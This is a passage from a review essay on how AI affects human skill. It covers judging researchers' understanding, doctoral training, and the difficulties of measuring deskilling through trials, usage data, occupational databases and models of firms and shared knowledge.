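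The video requirement is the only rule that tests understanding, and it is a fairly weak test. One author can speak for the whole team, so a co-author who understands nothing goes unnoticed. The video is due one to two weeks after the paper, so the team has time to rehearse an AI-written explanation, and viewers can't ask questions. Fortnow thinks reviewers would easily spot an AI-written script, but worries that they will mark down non-native English speakers.

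The videos run about 25 minutes each, so watching them all once would take the committee almost 700 hours, or seven hours per member. The committee expects reviewers to turn to the videos particularly when they suspect that the authors don't understand their paper. Reviewers could then catch someone who pasted in a proof without reading it, but they would learn much less about whether a competent speaker could have found the proof.

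### Hiring on three recent works

Unlike a conference, which judges papers, a department hiring a researcher has to judge the person, often for a whole career. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) finds problems with all the usual evidence. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so readers could never tell from a paper who did what. Disclosures of AI use will become less honest once committees use them to rank people. Recommendation letters were already inflated, and AI now seems to write many of them. Fortnow quotes a saying that deans can't read but can count, and paper counts rewarded people for publishing as many small results as possible even before chatbots.

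Fortnow recommends two changes that a group of theory faculty has proposed. First, committees should consider at most three works produced since July 2026, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. Second, they should test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example with longer technical interviews or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard.

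The first change removes the reward for publishing many papers. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funders already work this way. Research funders in Germany and the Netherlands judge a candidate's record on the few publications the candidate may attach, so candidates there have little reason to write a weak fourth paper. But evaluators can't tell who did the work just by limiting candidates to three papers. The limit may even favour candidates with access to the best AI, since three spectacular theorems now count for more than ten solid ones.

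The July cut-off also affects generations of researchers differently. A candidate who finished a doctorate in 2022 can show a long record from before AI could do research, but someone who starts one in 2027 will have no such record, like a newcomer to a freelance site who has no ratings. Evaluators will have to judge that person mostly by the test of understanding.

Questions at a blackboard are harder to prepare for than a video, but a candidate could still study an AI's proof for months and explain it well without being able to find one. That might satisfy a committee that wants colleagues who understand mathematics, but a committee that wants colleagues who discover it would need to watch candidates work on something unfamiliar, and an hour is a short time for research. Committees can also interview only a few people, so papers and letters will probably still decide who gets an interview.

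Etingof and Gerovitch would add mentoring and collaborative work to the evidence used to judge researchers. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, also calls for universities to reward more kinds of scholarly work, and acknowledges that its proposals may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. Students have to choose what to learn before the whole profession agrees on what to reward. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, asks committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they will reward.

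### What doctoral students should learn to do alone

Rivera (2026), in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, tells students at Purdue University that they become mature mathematicians by "wrestling with problems on your own", enduring confusion and following dead ends, and that without this maturity they can't evaluate what an AI gives them. This is a worry about never-skilling, based on the same idea as desirable difficulties. Rivera allows AI but requires students to say whether and how they use it. Weinreich, a mathematician quoted in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), is stricter and wants departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work and reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. Departments would struggle to enforce these rules, as universities do with bans on AI in coursework.

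Others put more weight on choosing questions and understanding the answers. Proofs and Prompts, a collective of geometers, accepts AI as a tool in its *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), but insists that mathematicians decide which questions are important and whether a result is interesting. Etingof (2026) advises beginners to make the most of AI to learn more mathematics, provided they understand the mathematics in everything they discuss with it.

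Koberda's position lies between these two. Graduate programmes should train what Koberda calls intellectual agency, which includes deciding which problems are worth pursuing, noticing one's own gaps and rejecting bad suggestions from people or machines. All of this requires technical skill, because someone who knows little of a field can't tell whether an argument is plausible or a generalization is natural. But Koberda does not think a mathematician must be able to carry out every hard argument unaided, and proposes that students train both alone and with AI.

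The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much unaided practice good judgement requires, and the evidence from other fields is limited. The experiment with the Trio library supports Rivera, because programmers with an assistant did worse at debugging than those without one. The few junior patent lawyers in Autor's trial showed no such loss. Both experiments were much shorter than a doctorate.

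Universities also have to decide what a doctorate certifies. A strong dissertation used to be evidence that its author had technical skill, persistence and some judgement. Koberda wants the dissertation and its oral defence to certify understanding and judgement as well as technical competence. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, would let students use tools as long as they take responsibility for the mathematics. An examiner can test understanding in an afternoon, but testing whether a student can choose good questions is much harder, because it can take years to see whether a question was worth asking, and a supervisor may have suggested it.

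AI may also learn to choose questions. Windows on Theory warns that anyone who expects AI to be incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. Koberda argues that even then, society would need people who can question what machines produce. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich maintains that people will also still be paid to do mathematics.

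The Riemann proof illustrates Koberda's point. The computer confirmed that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but mathematicians still have to work out the main ideas and connect them to what they already know. AI may soon explain those ideas and connections too, and readers will need training to follow the explanation.

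## Problems in measuring AI's effect on skill

Mathematicians disagree about how much unaided practice a doctoral student needs, and no experiment has run long enough to settle the question. The same is true of most professions. Researchers face several problems in measuring these effects, and fixing one often makes another worse.

### Short studies and long careers

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and people's abilities, notes that most of the experiments use short tasks, students or a single occupation. An effect that researchers measure minutes after taking the tool away could disappear within a week or grow over years. In one of the longer follow-ups, which Fan summarizes, 120 students studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used the chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. Even 45 days is short compared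 with the years a lawyer or surgeon takes to become an expert.

Slow effects are also hard to detect early. Suppose a tool makes trainees fall behind by two points a year on a test with a standard deviation of 15. After three months the gap is half a point, or 0.03 SD, and a trial would need about 28,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. After five years the gap is ten points, and about 75 people would be enough. Few trials have close to 28,000 participants. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, of which only 21 percent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

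Running a trial for five years would solve this problem but create others. Both groups improve with practice, people who take the same test twice do better because they know its format, and many participants leave. Keeping one group away from AI also becomes very hard.

### Control groups that use AI, and people who drop out

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that participants may use Grammarly, web search or other AI tools alongside the one under study. If a company releases a much better model halfway through the trial, the control group may start using it too.

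A simple formula shows how much this matters if the tool affects everyone equally:

measured gap = true effect × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

Suppose using AI lowers test scores by ten points, and 90 percent of a trial's AI group and 40 percent of its control group use it. The measured gap between the groups will be only five points. If everyone in both groups uses AI, there will be no gap, even though everyone has lost ten points. Supervising the test doesn't solve this, because the scores depend on how people studied in the preceding weeks.

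People who drop out of a study can bias its result in either direction. Suppose an AI group and a control group, each with 100 people, would both average 60 on the final test. If the 20 weakest people in the control group, who would have averaged 40, get discouraged and leave, the remaining 80 average 65. AI then seems to have lowered scores by five points. If the AI group loses its weakest members instead, AI seems to raise scores.

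Even a short study can lose many participants. In four-week trials that teachers ran with an AI tutor in secondary-school science in Britain, 30.7 percent of the pupils who took the first test missed the last one, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). The share who missed it differed somewhat between the groups.

Researchers can check how much the uneven loss of participants could bias a result. In their reading experiment, Liu and colleagues had 85 people in the AI group and 83 in the control group after excluding those who failed the opening question. They then removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, which favours AI. The AI group still solved 78 percent of the final questions, compared with 89 percent for the control group. This check works well when the groups differ by two people, but it would be of little use if a third of the participants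 were missing.

Self-selection causes a related problem. People choose both how to use a tool and whether to join a trial, and the firms and workers who volunteer may be keener on AI than those who don't.

### Workers' own estimates and tools that change

Asking people whether their skills have changed would be much cheaper, but their answers can easily mislead. Pupils in the Turkish trial and the Finnish accountants both got this wrong. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants answered the same survey three times, and their confidence that they could check AI's solutions to difficult problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent. The paper treats this as a sign that their skills were fading. But they may simply have found out how often AI makes mistakes that are hard to spot, which would mean their judgment had improved.

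Managers' impressions are also weak evidence of changes in skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already see deskilling. These leaders mostly see work that people did with AI, so they have little direct evidence of what their staff can do alone.

Even a well-run trial may be published after people have stopped using the tool it tested. The Turkish trial of GPT-4 and the customer-service study of GPT-3 both appeared in journals in 2025. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* argues that researchers should record which version of a tool they tested and repeat trials as it changes. One way to keep up is to have teachers run many small trials. But a four-week trial can't show whether pupils remember the material a year later, so researchers have to choose between studying the current tool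 and studying lasting skill.

Findings about what learners do will probably stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. A pupil who copies an answer skips the same practice whether the answer came from GPT-4 or a newer model. A newer model might still change the result, because it explains its answers better and makes fewer errors for the pupil to catch.

### The stock-formation gap

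Fan argues that AI companies' usage data leave out the most important part, how people acquire new skill, even though the data cover millions of people using current tools and so seem to solve the problems of scale and speed. Fan calls this omission the **stock-formation gap** because data on AI adoption mostly record people using their existing stock of skill, not forming new skill.

Records of chatbot use may not show how it affects people's skills. Suppose a senior lawyer and a trainee each ask a chatbot to draft the same contract clause. The senior lawyer could have written it and checks the draft in a minute, while the trainee has never written one and pastes the draft into the contract. The company's records of the two conversations may be almost identical. Measuring the effect on each lawyer's skill would require testing both without the chatbot, before and after they use it.

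An experienced programmer uses existing skill when writing in a familiar language but is learning when using a new library. A person's job title or years of experience therefore don't show whether a conversation with an AI is replacing practice they still need.

Usage data also come disproportionately from skilled work. Fan compared 670 American occupations and found that people used Claude for an average of 12 to 13 percent of the tasks in occupations that require a university degree, but less than 1 percent of the tasks in those that require little preparation. Coursework makes up about one in eight conversations on one large AI service, but the service doesn't record what the students learned.

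Controlled experiments measure what people can do without AI, but only in small groups. Fan concludes that the existing evidence can't show whether AI is weakening skills across a whole population.

Fan proposes a study that would link the two kinds of evidence, in these steps.

1. Students who use a chatbot in ordinary coursework agree to share their conversations with researchers.
2. They take a test without AI at the start, so that the researchers know each student's initial ability.
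3. Software labels each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting. People check a sample of the labels.
4. The students later take supervised tests without AI on the same topics, once soon after the work and once after a delay. Some problems are of a kind they have not seen before.
5. The researchers compare how students used AI with how much their unassisted scores changed.

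Fan expects effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in ordinary use, so the study would need thousands of students. Even then, it would compare students who chose how to use AI. Fan therefore adds an experiment that randomly assigns students to get answers, hints, feedback on an attempt, or only a judgment of the attempt from the same model. It would include both beginners and more advanced students, because beginners may not know how to use a hint.

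Fan ran two pilots that failed. In one, Fan tried to classify work tasks by their first verb, but the results often differed from the judgments of people who read the whole description. In the other, Fan used the conversations and grades of 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan couldn't attribute the difference to AI.

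Students who agree to share their conversations under the plan may differ from those who refuse, and people may use a chatbot more carefully when they know researchers will read what they write. The records could also be used to accuse students of cheating. Fan wants researchers, not instructors, to control them, and wants students to be able to refuse without academic penalty. The plan covers only students. A version for workers would need employers to allow regular tests without AI, and workers would want to know that they couldn't lose their job over a poor result.

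### Why occupational data measure jobs and not people

Economists often study skill through records of what occupations require, which already cover whole countries and many years. The main American source is O*NET, a database built largely from surveys of workers. For each occupation, it rates the importance of about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge, and the level of each that the job needs.

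Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used O*NET to study how job requirements changed between 2011 and 2025. They rated each requirement by multiplying its level by its importance, then compared the changes in these ratings with two measures of exposure to AI. One measure was based on AI models' scores on tests related to each ability, and the other on the number of AI publications and news items about that ability.

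Cantarella and colleagues found that within an occupation, the requirements more exposed to AI rose compared with the others. An exposure 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with a rise of about half a percentage point. But when they combined all the requirements of each occupation, the more exposed occupations had declined, and an exposure 0.25 higher went with a fall of about 3.5 points on the measure based on test scores and 6.5 points on the one based on publications. They conclude that jobs are becoming more specialized and need a narrower range of abilities.

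The first pattern shrank by more than half on one measure and disappeared on the other when the analysis used level alone, without importance. Workers may therefore rate some abilities as more important than before without needing much more of them. The evidence for a narrower range is also indirect, because the combined score would fall whether many abilities declined slightly or a few dropped out altogether.

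It is also unclear how much AI contributed to either pattern. The test scores begin in 2023, but the changes in requirements began in 2011, long before ChatGPT. The measure based on publications ranks stamina as the ability most exposed to AI, which fits research on robots better than research on chatbots. O*NET doesn't update every occupation every year, so the researchers sometimes had to use ratings from a later starting year or an earlier final year.

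In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated how many years of schooling each task in the American economy requires, based on the education levels of occupations with similar tasks. The average was 13.2 years for all tasks and 14.4 for those that people brought to Claude in November 2025. If the tasks brought to Claude disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would require less education on average, which Anthropic calls a net deskilling effect.

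Travel agents use Claude to plan tours (13.5 years of education required) and calculate costs (13.4 years), but still issue tickets (12.0 years) and collect payments (11.5 years) themselves. If these four tasks made up the whole job in equal parts, removing the first two would lower the average from 12.6 years to about 11.8. For property managers the average would rise, because they use Claude for record-keeping and still negotiate themselves.

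This calculation is hypothetical and does not record actual changes in these jobs. A worker who uses Claude for a task may still do part of it, and Claude succeeded less often on complex tasks. Years of schooling are also an imperfect measure of skill. Anthropic notes that its method gives a low rating to connecting wires to a circuit breaker, an electrician's task that takes expertise.

Both results concern the deskilling of jobs, and neither can show whether any person has become less able. A travel agent who stops planning tours can still plan one the next day, but the Finnish accountants lost knowledge that their job still required. Researchers could use O*NET to find occupations whose requirements are changing and then test the people who work in them.

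### The argument from calculators

Researchers also have to decide which skill to measure. Many people who grew up with calculators are bad at long division, and a test without calculators would show a large loss. Few employers would care, because calculators rarely fail, almost everybody has one, and they can handle any division. If AI tools become as dependable, a test without them will measure a skill that few people need, and performance with the tools will be the better measure.

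Fan describes how schools responded to earlier machines by teaching the harder mental work that the machines couldn't do. For example, pupils who spend less time on long division have more time for algebra. But the same approach may not work with AI, because students can hand over the harder work as well. In a set of about 575,000 student conversations with Claude, students most often delegated creating something new (39.8 percent) and analysing (30.2 percent).

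The four main replies to the calculator argument concern failures of the tool, tasks it can't do, the need to supervise it, and the knowledge that people share.

### When the tool is missing

Colonoscopy shows how to weigh a gain with a tool against a loss without it. The pooled trials found that the software added 8 percentage points to the detection rate. The Polish study found that the rate without the software fell by 6 points after doctors had begun using it. The cause of that fall is disputed, but suppose AI was responsible and both figures apply everywhere. If a share *q* of colonoscopies take place without the software, the average change in the detection rate is

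8 × (1 − q) − 6 × q = 8 − 14q

Patients as a whole gain as long as *q*, the share of procedures without the software, is below 8/14, or about 57 percent. If the software is missing from one procedure in ten, the average rate still rises by 6.6 points. On these figures, a hospital would be wrong to give up the software just to protect its doctors' skill.

However, the calculation assumes that doctors using the software do 8 points better than they did before it arrived. If the software instead adds 8 points to a skill that has already fallen by 6, the net gain is only 2 points, and patients overall stop benefiting once a quarter of procedures are done without it. In Poland, the detection rate was about 3 points below its old level even with the software on. If AI caused that whole fall, patients were worse off both with and without the software.

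A hospital therefore needs to measure its doctors' performance before it introduces the software, and afterwards both with and without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* likewise calls for separate measures of what individuals can do alone, what an organization knows, and what people and AI can do together.

Singh and colleagues model how a firm might decide how much skill to keep in reserve. The AI outperforms the worker when it functions, but it sometimes fails. The firm chooses how much of the work to pass through the worker. Involving the worker lowers output today but preserves a skill the firm may need later.

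In the model, workers lose skill when AI does the work and gain it by staying involved. The share of work that must pass through a worker to keep their skill constant is

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Singh and colleagues use an example in which unused skill fades at a rate of γ = 0.3 and people learn at a rate of φ = 0.5. At these rates, a worker must stay involved in 63 percent of the work if the AI fails 35 percent of the time (π = 0.35), and in 92 percent if it fails only 5 percent of the time (π = 0.05). As Bainbridge argued in 1983, a more reliable tool gives people less practice at working without it. It also gives the firm less reason to pay for that practice.

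A firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they learn the most from it and raising their skill adds the least to wages. The firm stops once they are skilled enough to take over if the AI fails. If workers can change jobs, they prefer jobs in which they learn, and a firm may give more practice to its better workers to attract them. Beginners could then get less practice than before.

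The results come from assumptions, not data on firms. One assumption is that people who are already better than the AI keep their skill however little they practise, which doesn't fit pilots or others whose skills fade without use. Firms also consider only their own losses, so a hospital that pays nothing for a missed adenoma has less reason to keep its doctors in practice than its patients would like.

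### Tasks beyond the tool

Unlike a calculator, an AI model can do one task very well and fail at another that looks equally hard. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua (who ran the recruiter experiment) and several colleagues, uses the term "jagged frontier" for this uneven boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do well.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at BCG. About half developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. The others recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in using it.

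On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the steps, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better answers. On the brand question, GPT-4 led more of them to the wrong answer. The researchers had designed the task so that the spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had also been trained to use it.

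The consultants without AI therefore had a skill that still mattered. But the researchers wrote the brand question so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and it was the only such task, so the result doesn't show how often these tasks come up at work. The experiment also used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may answer the question correctly. The experiment is better evidence that people can't easily tell which tasks an AI tool will get wrong than that AI will keep failing at any particular task.

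### Supervising AI

People also need skill to check AI's work, even when the AI rarely fails. Singh and colleagues report that AI now writes about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. These engineers mostly contribute judgment about code they did not write.

On the brand question, graders who didn't know the right answer rated how clear and persuasive each recommendation was, from 1 to 10. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. Wrong recommendations written with AI would have more easily misled a manager who judged them by how well they were argued.

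This reply doesn't show that supervisors need every skill the AI has taken over. A manager could catch the error by reading the interview notes, without being able to do the whole analysis quickly. Researchers could measure the ability to catch errors directly by giving people AI work with known errors, as the patent trial did in its review task, and counting how many they find. Supervisors may also use a second AI system to check the first, and then they need to judge disagreements between the two.

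### Knowledge that people share

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how people could collectively end up knowing less even if each of them is better off using AI. Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the particular case. People who work on a case learn about both.

A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns what is wrong with the patient, and other doctors may later benefit from what the case reveals about the disease. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to investigate, so less new knowledge reaches other doctors. With less general knowledge to build on, investigating the next case becomes less rewarding, and doctors make even less effort.

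In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, general knowledge eventually disappears if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. They call this knowledge collapse. More accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run, even though each person was right to use it. In the model, a better way of collecting and sharing what people discover always helps.

The paper suggests that regulators could deliberately make AI's advice less precise. The MIT Stone Center, which published it, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. A theoretical model is weak support for a policy that would give patients worse advice now in return for a benefit that nobody has measured.

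Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow after people turned to chatbots, and that people read and wrote Wikipedia articles less on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But fewer questions on a website does not necessarily mean less knowledge, since many of the missing questions may have been routine or repeated.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats each generation as identical people who never overlap with the next. Older people can pass on what they know, and some people will keep learning because they enjoy it. Robbins argues that adding overlapping generations would change the paper's main results about stability.

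AI can also add to general knowledge. Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's part in designing new proteins. They also found that if AI can produce new knowledge without people, some knowledge survives even when people stop making an effort. Their warning still applies if AI's discoveries can't fully replace people's. To test it, researchers would have to measure what a whole profession knows and how much of it is new, as well as what each member can do alone.
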